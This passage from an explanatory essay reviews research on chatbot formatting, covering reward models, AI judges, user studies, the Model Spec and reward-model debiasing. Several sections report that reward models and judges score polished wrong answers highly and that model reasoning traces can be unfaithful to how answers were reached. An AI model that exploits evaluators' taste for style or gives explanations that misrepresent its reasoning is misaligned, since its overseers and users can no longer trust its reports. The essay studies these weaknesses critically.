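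Someone reading the bullets could do the same sum, but couldn't tell whether the chatbot had done it. The list doesn't show whether the interest counts for or against replacing the heater, or how much it matters. It also replaces "unless" with "consider", so the reader no longer learns that moving would reverse the advice.

Edward Tufte, a specialist in information design, made a similar complaint about slides in *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint* (2003), arguing that bullets break reasoning into fragments and leave out how the fragments relate. His examples of bad slides show that bullets can hide a connection, but not how often readers miss one. An experiment could plant a faulty inference in an argument, show it to some readers as prose and to others as bullets, and count how many in each group noticed the fault.

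Defenders of lists can reply that explicit steps expose gaps. The advice about the water heater also works as a numbered list:

> 1. A failure within two winters is more likely than not.
> 2. The expected extra cost of waiting is therefore more than $300.
> 3. Waiting saves only $200 in interest.
> 4. So it is better to replace it now, unless you expect to move before winter.

This version is easier to check than the prose because the reader can test each step separately and would notice if the second were missing. It works because it keeps "therefore", "only", "so" and "unless". The fault in the house-style version is that it replaced those words with labels, and a chatbot could keep the words while still using lists.

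Prose can also hide gaps, since a writer can put "therefore" between two unrelated sentences. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) asked people to rate one text by an AI and one by a person. About 54% preferred the human text, but some of them mistook its off-topic passages and missing logic for smooth, coherent argument. People who thought the AI text was at least as good praised its clear structure and didn't notice that its evidence was fabricated. The study used only one text of each kind, so it can't isolate the effect of structure from the texts' other differences. Still, it suggests that readers can mistake either fluency or visible structure for sound reasoning.

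### When polish passes for correctness

Software that checks only an answer's form can't catch a mistake in its content. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models can produce a "wrong answer, valid schema". Reward models and AI judges are supposed to assess the content, but good presentation can mislead them too.

#### Reward models

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers about general knowledge, maths, code and safety. Each answer came in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed in markdown, which gave nine pairings per question. The "hard" score covers the three pairings in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and the "easy" score covers the three in which the right answer does.

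The top reward model, from the Skywork series, chose correctly in 89.0% of easy pairs, 74.7% of pairs with matching styles, and 46.6% of hard pairs. Guessing would score 50%. On hard maths pairs, it chose correctly in 28.4%, so it usually scored the more elaborate wrong solution higher than the correct one.

One added clause was enough for another reward model to score a false answer above a true one. A correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat received a reward of 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the reward only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised it to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted chance that people prefer the longer false answer to the true one is about 54%.

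The hard score doesn't isolate the effect of markdown, because the markdown versions were also longer. On the safety questions, they had more than twice as many tokens as the detailed plain versions. Shortening a maths solution can also remove steps that a careful grader would want to see, so some of the preference for elaborate answers may be reasonable. SOLAR 10.7B didn't share this preference and tended to favour the simpler answer, scoring 57.5% on easy pairs and 69.4% on hard ones.

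Later results are only a little better. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average hard score of 52.5% for five reward models. Four date from 2024, and the newest, a small Skywork model, scored highest, at 60.0%. Editing the part of each model that turns its internal representation of an answer into a reward raised the average to 60.8%.

#### AI judges

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had AI judges score answers on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and also give an overall score. Across the chatbots they compared, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.881 with correctness and 0.114 with conciseness. A judge that rates an answer highly for other reasons may also give it a high style score, so these correlations don't prove that style determined the overall scores.

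Their second experiment is better evidence of cause. They altered one chatbot's answers in a particular way and measured how much its score fell:

| Change | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges give more weight to style than to accuracy. But the sarcasm they added affected every sentence, while the factual error affected only one claim in each answer. The judge, GPT-4o mini, may also have missed many of the errors rather than detected them and given them little weight. Either way, training a chatbot on such verdicts would reward tone far more than factual accuracy. None of the four changes they made specifically tested headers or bullets.

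Stronger judges are less swayed by padding and answer order. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how judges respond to harmless padding. Its bias index was 0.547 for a very small Qwen model and about 0.13 for MiniMax's models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The newer judges hardly ever changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places.

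Padding the better answer still led the new judges to switch to the other answer in some cases, which suggests that they sometimes mark padding down. That may be partly justified, because padding makes an answer less clear. Markdown may be a more persistent problem, since most of the judges in Soumik's experiment preferred it even when the content was the same.

Judges that are cheaper to run could bring back old weaknesses. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

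#### Human readers

Earlier work cited by Lukassen and colleagues found that rich formatting and fake references swayed human judges as well as AI ones. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged chatbots' solutions to problems about digital circuits. Across seven questions, 68% of their judgements called an incorrect solution correct. The study attributes this to plausible explanations, but it had no group that saw the solutions without explanations, so the problems may instead have been too hard for the students.

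Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did include such a group. They recruited 125 high school graduates and gave each one eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus each time they judged correctly. The percentages below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall figures.

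| What participants saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Explanation defending the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, traces and one-sided explanations each raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 points, but of wrong answers by only two to five. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the smaller increases could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues conclude that both kinds of text persuade people whether or not the AI is right, which is stronger than these results support. The explanations seem to have carried some real information, but they did not help people reject mistakes.

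The arguments for and against came closest to doing so. This is relevant to the water heater example because an answer that keeps the case against its own advice gives the reader a way to test that advice. The study didn't vary headers, bullets or bold type, so it can't show whether a neater layout makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

### Does the explanation match how the model got there?

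A model may have produced its answer in a different way from the numbered steps it lists, even though the steps look like a record of how it worked. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the process that led to the answer.

According to earlier research that Palod and colleagues review, reasoning traces don't reliably reflect how a model reached its answer, and models can produce correct answers after traces that make no sense to a reader. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of the traces, which puts readers a step further from the model's reasoning. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study rated traces and summaries as the least helpful texts for understanding how the AI had reached its answer.

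Researchers can easily test the faithfulness of an AI judge's reasoning by adding an irrelevant cue and seeing whether it changes the verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favoured responses labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled as written in 1950. On one dataset, swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points and Gemini's by 4. The paper describes this influence as unacknowledged, so a reader who saw only a judge's stated reasons would not know that the label had mattered.

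An unfaithful explanation can still be a good argument. The four steps about the water heater are valid however the chatbot arrived at its advice, and a reader can check them. The problem arises when readers can't check the steps and take their neatness as a sign that the model worked carefully. Bullets and headers may strengthen that impression, but rewriting the explanation in plain paragraphs wouldn't make it more faithful.

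#### When ten answers agree

Repeated answers can also give a false impression of certainty. One common way to estimate how sure a model is involves asking it the same question several times and sorting the answers into groups that say the same thing. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the uncertainty is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Ten answers that split evenly between two groups give an H of 0.69. If all ten fall into one group, H is 0, which suggests the model is certain.

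This works only if a model's answers vary more when it is likely to be wrong. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single group. H is 0 for these questions whether that answer is true or false, so H can't be used to separate the model's mistakes from its correct answers.

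Sampling with more randomness hardly helped, since 38% of the questions still produced a single group of answers at a high setting. Grouping answers more loosely, by their embeddings, raised that share to 79%. Much of this repetition seems to come from post-training, as Liu's comparisons with base models suggested.

Token entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, still gives some information about whether an answer is right. On the questions where all ten answers agreed, a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all of TruthfulQA the figure was only 52%, so token entropy is a weak substitute there. On school maths it was 72%. Answering only the half of the maths problems with the lowest estimated uncertainty raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%.

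Liu's results concern content more than layout. The method groups answers by wording or meaning, and ten answers could agree completely with or without bullets. The results also come from open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the rates for the largest chatbots may differ.

Asking several chatbots doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If five of them are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found this kind of dependence among AI judges and warns that majority voting doesn't reliably improve their verdicts. A user who gets the same answer from two chatbots should therefore treat it as weaker confirmation than agreement between two people who worked separately.

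## When does the format help or hinder the reader?

An answer can preserve its reasoning and still have a layout that suits the reader badly. How well the layout seems to suit the reader depends on whether researchers measure what people pick at a glance, what they understand or can do afterwards, or what they would choose after long use. Someone comparing the two answers about leftovers might pick the bulleted one because it looks thorough, yet remember the two-hour limit better from the prose. After a hundred answers like these, the same person might rely on the bold phrases or be tired of them. Most of the evidence for the house style comes from quick choices.

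### What a quick vote captures

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) analysed 241,768 Arena comparisons from 2024 and 2025. The conversations averaged 1.31 turns, so most people voted after a single question, before they could have used the answer to cook a meal or send an email. On Compar:IA, bold type had much less influence once users had asked a second question.

Some people hardly read the answers before they judge them. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to track the gaze of 59 crowd workers as they asked chatbots about Wikipedia topics. On average, the workers paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. Some read steadily to the end, while others turned back partway or barely read the answer at all. They had to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds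 on each topic. Voters on a public site have no such requirements, so they may read even less.

Chang and colleagues also randomly varied whether they told the chatbots to use bullet points. Including this instruction in their statistical model did not improve its predictions of which of two answers a worker would prefer. This is only weak evidence against a large effect of bullets, because there were just 695 side-by-side comparisons and the chatbots may often have used bullets without the instruction.

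People's choices also depend on the goal they have in mind. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 200 participants each compared ten pairs of answers, one from an ordinary model and one from a version trained to act less like an oracle on personal questions. Participants chose the retrained version 46% of the time by default, but 53% of the time when the researchers had them think about self-discovery. The shift is small, and the answers differed in more than layout.

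This is a problem for anyone who treats votes as a measure of benefit. Caoui estimates that the value people get from chatbots rose by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025, and attributes about 40% of the gain to the length, formatting, readability and tone of the answers. The calculation counts an answer as more valuable if people are more likely to vote for it, so a formatted answer that readers picked but understood less would still count as a gain.

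### What readers take away

People don't always learn more from the answers they trust more. In *The paradox of information abundance* (2025), people read answers to how-to questions and then took an unexpected multiple-choice test. They found ChatGPT's detailed answers more trustworthy and informative than Google's concise ones, but the Google answers led to higher test scores. Because the answers differed in length and detail, the result doesn't isolate the effect of bullets or headers.

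A larger set of seven experiments, with more than 10,000 participants, compared chatbot summaries with ordinary web searches. People who used a chatbot came away with shallower knowledge and fewer concrete facts, according to Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources*. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* adds that the result held even when ChatGPT provided links, which only about a quarter of some 800 participants clicked. The most likely explanation is that searchers had to read and combine several sources themselves, which has little to do with layout.

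Experiments that changed only the appearance of a text found small effects or none. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) showed about 600 people text excerpts in one of three formats: an interface resembling ChatGPT, raw text or a Wikipedia page. The three groups did not differ significantly in how credible they found the excerpts, how many errors they made afterwards or how long they took to read. But the study varied the interface around the excerpts rather than turning paragraphs into lists.

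*Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (2024) tested icons and word-sized graphics placed within a text. In one experiment, readers took 52 seconds with the graphics and 64 seconds without them, but they understood the text no better, answering about 65% of the questions correctly either way.

Ratings of clarity can't replace such tests. In *Auto-Slides* (2025), 24 researchers learned about unfamiliar papers from automatically generated slides and from a GPT-4 chat, and rated the slides higher for clarity, organisation and support for understanding. But the slides had figures and diagrams as well as bullet points, and the researchers may have overestimated how much they understood.

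### What people want after long use

Using a chatbot can change what people want from it. In two experiments from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person next time. The researchers caution that participants chose immediately afterwards, so the shift might not last. If formatting works the same way, people who are used to bullets may ask for them even when prose would serve them better.

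Experienced users may also want more direct answers than newcomers do. *Substance over Style* (2025) compared conversational styles in health-coaching chatbots. It found that 29.2% of people with moderate to extensive chatbot experience ranked the directive coach first, while nobody with less experience did. Experience may have made people impatient for an answer, or people who like direct answers may use chatbots more.

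A longer trial could separate these explanations. The emotional-support researchers worked with OpenAI on an experiment in which people talked to an AI every day for a month, with the type of conversation assigned at random. A similar trial could give some people prose and others house-style answers for a month, test what they learned, and then let them choose between the two formats.

### Following steps, looking things up and comparing options

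Instructions are the clearest case for a numbered list, because the order matters and the reader keeps looking away from the screen to do something. A cook can return to step 6 without rereading the page. In Caoui's data, formatting won the most votes in requests for information and practical guidance, but people cast those votes before following any instructions. A better test would count the mistakes people make when they assemble a shelf from a list or from paragraphs.

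Structure also helps people find a particular fact in a long text. The best evidence comes from older research on reading, including *Towards Optimizing OCR for Accessibility* (2022), a study of text that software had extracted from images. Participants correctly identified subheadings 18.75% of the time in unformatted text and 68.75% of the time when important text was in bold. In a second task, accuracy rose from 25% without visual cues to 81.25% with both emphasis and structure. Adding the first level of formatting cut the median time from 91 seconds to 20.

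These effects are large, but the sample was probably tiny, since the percentages are all multiples of one-sixteenth. Subheadings are also bound to be hard to find when they look like the rest of the text. The results support formatting texts that readers need to search, but they don't support formatting three-sentence answers.

People who skim depend on visual cues. According to *Scim* (2022), earlier research found that people sorting through scientific papers scrolled quickly and looked mainly at section headers and highly visual content. Readers are generally not accurate at spotting the passages relevant to their goals. A good header can help them find the right passage, but when an answer puts "Yes, you can" in bold, they can miss the exception in the next sentence.

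Tables suit comparisons along several dimensions. Suppose someone is choosing between three phone contracts and cares about price, data, length and roaming. In prose, the reader has to pick 12 facts out of the sentences and match them up, while a table puts all the prices in one column. If the question is only which contract is cheapest, one sentence is enough. Caoui finds that voters value tables most in requests for information and practical guidance, while tables make little difference or even count against an answer in writing tasks. This evidence again comes from votes, so it doesn't show whether people using a table choose a better contract.

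### Following an argument

A list can easily drop the logical links that an argument needs. One small experiment suggests that a format that shows these links can save effort. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), 18 graduate students each worked through six questions with AI reasoning in three formats: a debate transcript, a voting-based format, and a graph connecting the reasoning steps.

Comprehension was 82% with the graph, 82% with the voting format and 79% with the transcript, and none of the differences was significant. The graph took the least effort, scoring 0.9 points lower than the voting format on a five-point scale. It also tended to be the fastest, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

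With only 36 trials per format, the study could have missed a moderate difference in comprehension. It also did not compare bullets with prose, so it only suggests that readers benefit from seeing how the steps depend on each other.

### Emotional conversation

A person who writes that their father has just died probably doesn't want a reply with the header "Coping Strategies". Headed sections can make a reply feel like a leaflet, though someone who asks what to do about the funeral may still want a checklist. The available evidence is about tone rather than layout. In a study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were more likely than the other participants to say their chosen AI had understood them best,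 but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

However, people don't always prefer a warmer chatbot. In the pilot study for *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people rated an exercise coach without expressions of empathy as more enjoyable and satisfying than an empathetic one. The empathetic coach expressed empathy in every message, and its messages were generally longer. Participants' main complaints included repetition and overly long replies. An expression of empathy that suits one message can become tiresome when the chatbot repeats it in every message, and the same could be true of headers and summary lines.

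### Fiction and email drafts

Stories rarely need bullets or bold key phrases, except when the plot includes a document such as a shopping list. Signposting may be the more likely problem in fiction, since a closing sentence that explains the moral restates the story's point, as a summary line restates an answer's. An experiment could remove such sentences and ask readers which version they would rather continue reading, but the studies discussed here did not test this.

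An email draft has two readers, the user who requests it and the person who receives it. Structure can help the recipient of a long work email with several questions to answer, but it looks odd in a note to a friend. Pasting the draft into an email can also leave stray asterisks in it. A vote on the draft records the user's first impression but not the recipient's.

The sender may also care whether the text sounds like them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Jaques, 2026) reports that heavy users of AI help were significantly more likely to say their writing was less creative and not in their own voice. This finding comes from essays rather than emails and doesn't address layout.

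There is stronger evidence that chatbots narrow the variation in people's own writing. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues studied more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026, according to SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026). Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts became less varied in linguistic complexity after ChatGPT launched. Growing AI use predicted the decline for the stories and abstracts, but not clearly for the news. The researchers also had three models polish stories and abstracts written before ChatGPT. They report that this reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%, except when Llama 3 corrected the abstracts' grammar, which raised the variance slightly but not significantly. In other texts, polishing made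 it harder for classifiers to infer traits such as the writer's age and personality. The study measured language rather than layout, so it shows that model-assisted writing is becoming more uniform, but not that people are adopting chatbots' formatting.

### Listening instead of reading

Visual formatting doesn't help someone listening to a voice assistant. Speech software has to drop the markdown symbols or read them aloud, and a table read cell by cell is hard to follow. Listeners also can't glance back at an earlier bullet. Spoken answers therefore need some of the signposting that is superfluous on a screen. Opening with "There are three steps" lets listeners know how much to expect, and "first" and "then" replace the numbers of a written list.

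Screen readers read a display aloud to blind and partially sighted people. If a chat site converts markdown into properly coded headings and lists, a screen-reader user can jump from heading to heading and hear how many items a list has. The user can't jump this way to a bold line that only looks like a heading. Headings in a long answer could therefore matter more to a blind user than to a sighted one, though in a short answer they just add to what the user has to listen to.

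The case for both kinds of listening is based on how the software works, not on experiments with chatbot answers. The 2022 accessibility study tested visual cues, so its large gains may not apply to speech. To find out, researchers would need to time screen-reader users looking for a fact in differently coded versions of the same answer.

### Different users, one default

Preferences differ between users as well as between tasks. Caoui tried to separate the two with a discrete-choice model, which economists use to infer what people value from what they choose. In simplified form, it gives each voter a taste for each feature of an answer:

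taste = average + adjustment for the prompt + σ × ν.

The prompt adjustment depends on what the user asked. The last term is the voter's personal taste. Each voter's ν comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ measures how much voters differ. The formula also includes the models' benchmark scores and an overall quality for each model.

The table shows results from the fullest version. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of users who would prefer more of the feature for a typical prompt.

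| Feature | Average taste | Spread between users (σ) | Users who prefer more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold phrases | 0.094 | 0.617 | 56% |
| Bulleted items | 0.028 | 0.248 | 54% |
| Numbered items | 0.048 | 0.273 | 57% |
| Headers | 0.037 | 0.424 | 53% |
| A table | 0.213 | 0.970 | 59% |
| Length | 0.682 | 1.053 | 74% |

A clear majority of users prefer longer responses, but users are almost evenly split on formatting features. The average preferences for headers and bulleted items aren't statistically distinguishable from zero.

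If two answers are equally good but one has about 26 more bold phrases (one standard deviation in this data), the average user would pick the one with more bold 52% of the time. A user whose taste for bold is one standard deviation above average would pick it 67% of the time, and a user one standard deviation below average only 37%. If optimisation turns the average user's slight preference into regular use of bold, about 44% of users get more bold type than they want.

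The kind of task explains less of this variation than one might expect. Within each topic, the preference for bold had a standard deviation of less than 0.09 between prompts, compared with 0.617 between users. Preferences for models' abilities, such as coding and general knowledge, varied more between prompts than between users. People broadly agree that a coding question needs a model that can code, but they don't agree as much on how the answer should look.

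The estimated spread between users may be too high, though. The data had only about 1.5 comparisons per user or session, and the 2025 data didn't link one person's sessions. Caoui also reduced each prompt to three numbers, so if two people voted differently because their questions differed in some other way, the model could count that as a difference in taste. Arena's users are also more technical than the general public. The conclusion that tastes vary widely is more reliable than the exact percentages.

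Meanwhile, the answers on Arena became more heavily formatted. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the average answer went from 6 bold phrases to 18 and from 5 bulleted items to 14.5, while its length rose from 563 tokens to 995. Formatting therefore grew faster than length, although users on the site preferred it only slightly on average. The mix of models also changed over that period, so individual chatbots may not have formatted more.

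### Adapting the answer to the person or the request

Personalisation could help if a chatbot can learn what each user wants. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants preferred a personalised response to a standard one in 62% of comparisons. The responses differed mostly in timing, communication style and how much the assistant did without asking. People often cared about the same qualities but wanted opposite things, such as more or less detail. These results suggest individual settings are useful, although the researchers didn't test headers or lists separately.

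Those settings are hard to guess from a user's profile. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which personality did not predict how long people wanted replies to be. The user's knowledge of the subject may be a better guide. Novices using a chatbot for laptop advice felt they learned more when it explained each technical term in a sentence.

In the user study for *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), some participants wanted the system to remember their preferences, while others liked being able to change them during a conversation. A permanent setting such as "always use bullets" would just replace the company's uniform style with a personal one, even though the same person may want a table when comparing contracts and plain paragraphs when talking about a divorce.

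Choosing a layout to suit each request is a different skill from producing a specified one. *FMBench* (Wang, Zhou and Ding, 2026) tests the second skill, although it describes the task as adaptive formatting. A model has to reorganise a document into the sections, lists, tables and quotations specified in the prompt, without changing the document's content or order. The benchmark has 1,100 documents, 300 of them for testing. Additional training raised Qwen3 8B's score for preserving meaning from 0.935 to 0.951, but its structure score only from 0.970 to 0.971.

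The structure score may not detect changes in layout. It compares an AI-written summary of the model's output with a summary of the reference document, and a summary can be the same whether the original had bullets or paragraphs. Wang and colleagues accept that some formatting choices are subjective, and call for user studies of readability, trust and success at a task. To test whether a model can choose a suitable layout, a benchmark would have to leave the format out of the prompt, include tasks that suit different layouts, such as recipes and condolence letters, and measure how well readers could use the answers.

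## How can developers and users change the default?

Most requests to a chatbot don't mention layout, so the company has to choose a default. OpenAI has written part of its default into the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI describes the Model Spec's section on style as default guidance on formatting and delivery.

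### Published rules and product updates

Under the version of 27 October 2025, the assistant should use bold type and lists judiciously, and write its answers in markdown unless someone specifies otherwise. These rules are compatible because a plain paragraph is also valid markdown. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI planned a setting called "interactive" that would switch between a chatty style in markdown and output with minimal formatting.

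OpenAI classes both rules as guidelines, the lowest level of authority in the document, so developers and users can override them with an instruction. In OpenAI's examples of good answers, the assistant responds to a question about the capital of France with one sentence naming Paris instead of a list of facts about the country. It replies to people who feel sad or dread Monday in short paragraphs without headers or bullets.

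The document may even encourage one element of the house style, the stock closing. It discourages endings that wrap up a conversation, such as "Talk soon!", and when a user says thanks, it approves the reply "No problem. Anything else I can help you with?" Qiu and colleagues would count that offer as a stock closing. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser phrases such as "If you want…", according to its release notes. A rule about keeping conversations open could have contributed to those phrases, but the notes don't give a cause.

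According to the same notes, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 to give "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". OpenAI had been asking for judicious formatting since at least October 2025, so the written rule evidently hadn't reduced bullets as much as the company wanted. The notes give no figures for how much the update changed.

A company can also adjust a default without retraining the model. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Users can choose a base style in ChatGPT's settings and adjust warmth and emoji separately.

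### Asking for plain prose

The simplest way for a user to change the default is to ask for prose. Freeburg had twelve models from five companies write 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, although Gemini 2.5 Pro covered only three. Each model wrote once with a prompt that didn't mention format and once with a prompt that told it to use flowing prose without markdown, headers, bullet points, bold text or lists.

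Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, used no markdown even before they were told not to. Nine of the other ten stopped using it completely when told to. The exception, Claude Haiku 3.5, went from 5.36 markdown features per 1,000 words to 0.9. These models can therefore write without formatting, and a one-sentence instruction removed most or all of the markdown they used by default. Essays are an easy case, though, because people expect them in paragraphs. Freeburg didn't test requests for instructions or comparisons, where models are probably more inclined to use lists.

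The instruction didn't mention em dashes, and its effect on them varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 9.09 em dashes per 1,000 words to 0.19, while GPT-4.1's fell only from 10.62 to 9.10. Freeburg then repeated the test on four models and added a third prompt that also banned em dashes. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
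|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No markdown or em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Even under the ban, GPT-4.1 used more em dashes than Freeburg found in eight published human essays, which averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words. (Individual essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12.)

Freeburg thinks em dashes survive because they are a structural habit from markdown but also ordinary punctuation, so an instruction against formatting doesn't remove them. But that instruction removed nearly all of Claude's. A simpler reason for GPT-4.1's failure is that an em dash could fit into almost any sentence, while a writer decides on a header only a few times per essay. If an essay has 50 places for an em dash, a model that avoids it 95% of the time will still use two or three on average.

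Models may also follow style instructions less closely as a text gets longer. When Freeburg banned em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used about a third of its usual number in the 1,000-word essays, and half when he asked for 5,000 words on three topics. Claude Opus used none at either length.

Every essay in the study answered a single prompt, so the results don't show whether chatbots keep following the instruction throughout a conversation. In a long chat, the instruction gets further from the latest message while the chatbot's own replies accumulate as examples of how to answer. Those examples could help keep later replies in prose or, once one reply slips back into bullets, lead to more bullets. Researchers could test this by giving the instruction once, continuing for 30 exchanges and counting the markdown elements in each reply.

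Removing markdown leaves much of the house style in place. Freeburg counted only markdown, so an essay could open with "There are several key reasons" and still pass. When Sun and colleagues told models to write in plain text, a classifier could still recognise them easily.

### Retraining the reward model

A user's instruction changes only one conversation, but developers can try to change the default by correcting the reward model before they use it to train the chatbot. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds invented comparisons to the reward model's training data.

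For lists, the researchers start with pairs of answers in which neither contains a list. They instruct GPT-4o to rewrite the losing answer as a list and change nothing else. The original winner stays the winner, so only the losing answer now contains a list. The researchers then fine-tune the reward model on a mix of these new pairs and ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, which they include to keep the training data from becoming too artificial.

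Suppose an annotator preferred a correct paragraph about storing leftovers to one that said leftovers could sit out overnight. Developers could create a new training pair in which the correct paragraph is preferred to a bulleted version of the bad advice. A reward model that gave extra points for bullets would do worse on this pair, so training would reduce those points.

The average rate at which reward models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% across the five features in the study. The rate fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

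Before the correction, the reward models chose structured answers as often as people did, so they had no excess to remove. The list loses in every invented pair, which teaches a reward model that lists are bad, when the aim was only to stop it from overrating them. The increase is only about five more disagreements per 100 pairs, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, the same treatment helped with jargon and hurt with lists, so developers need to measure people's preference before they correct a reward model.

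### Separating style from quality

Developers can also identify and remove the part of the reward score that comes from style. ODIN, an early version of this approach from 2024, splits the reward into two outputs. One learns to track an answer's length, while the other learns to predict preferences without relying on length. Developers then discard the length output and train the chatbot on the other. ODIN requires retraining the reward model, which newer methods are designed to avoid.

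#### Fixing neurons in place

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) adjust the reward model while it scores an answer instead of changing its training. Their method, CIRM, covers length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the question's wording, exclamation marks and bold type. They used 500 examples from RewardBench to find the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly, positively or negatively, with each feature. When the model scores a new answer, CIRM sets those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to their median values from the 500 examples. The neurons then have the same values for a long answer as for a short one, so they can't contribute to a difference in score.

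It did little for formatting. When the better answer had fewer paragraph breaks than the worse one, accuracy fell slightly for both reward models tested, from 75.6% to 74.9% for FsfairX and from 90.7% to 89.6% for GRM. When the better answer had less bold type, accuracy didn't change. Every score in the bold-type test was either 66.67% or 100%, which suggests the test had only about three pairs. The study didn't cover lists or headers.

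Shinoda and colleagues also used the corrected reward models to label preference data, then trained chatbots on the labels with DPO. Llama 3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval was 51.2% with the corrected FsfairX and 49.7% with the original. GPT-4 Turbo judged those comparisons, and it strongly favoured bold type in Zhang and colleagues' test, so the small gain is not evidence that the chatbot formatted less.

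#### Editing the final step

BIASREDUCER, the method developed by Liu and colleagues, changes only the last calculation in the reward model. By that point the network has turned an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r = w · h + b.

The researchers first train an encoder to recognise how h changes with features such as length, formatting, confidence and emoji. It learns from natural differences between answers and from rewrites that alter one feature at a time. For each feature they then calculate a direction, C, in which h tends to move as the feature increases. The edit removes some of the weight that the reward places on that direction:

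w′ = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C.

When λ is 0, nothing changes. When λ is 1, the reward no longer depends on movement along C.

The choice of λ matters because a full edit can also remove credit for quality. Suppose, for simplicity, that h has just two numbers, one for quality and one for formatting, with weights of 1 and 0.64. If formatting is unrelated to quality in the data, C is (0, 1), and a full edit leaves weights of 1 and 0, as intended. If formatted answers also tend to be better, C might be (0.6, 0.8). The full edit then gives weights of about 0.33 and −0.25, so it removes two-thirds of the credit for quality and penalises formatting. To limit this damage, Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes the scores most without losing more than a fixed amount of accuracy on separate test data.

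BIASREDUCER also selects which edits to apply to each new set of answers. It ranks the features by how strongly the rewards depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores. It doesn't require data on which answers people preferred.

Liu and colleagues tested the edit on pairs from Arena in which style and the human preference conflict. Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, while retraining with RRM, an existing method, raised it to only 37.6%. Guessing would score 50%, so the edit removed much of the bias towards the wrong answer but left the reward models, on average, about as accurate as guessing. One reward model reached 69.6%.

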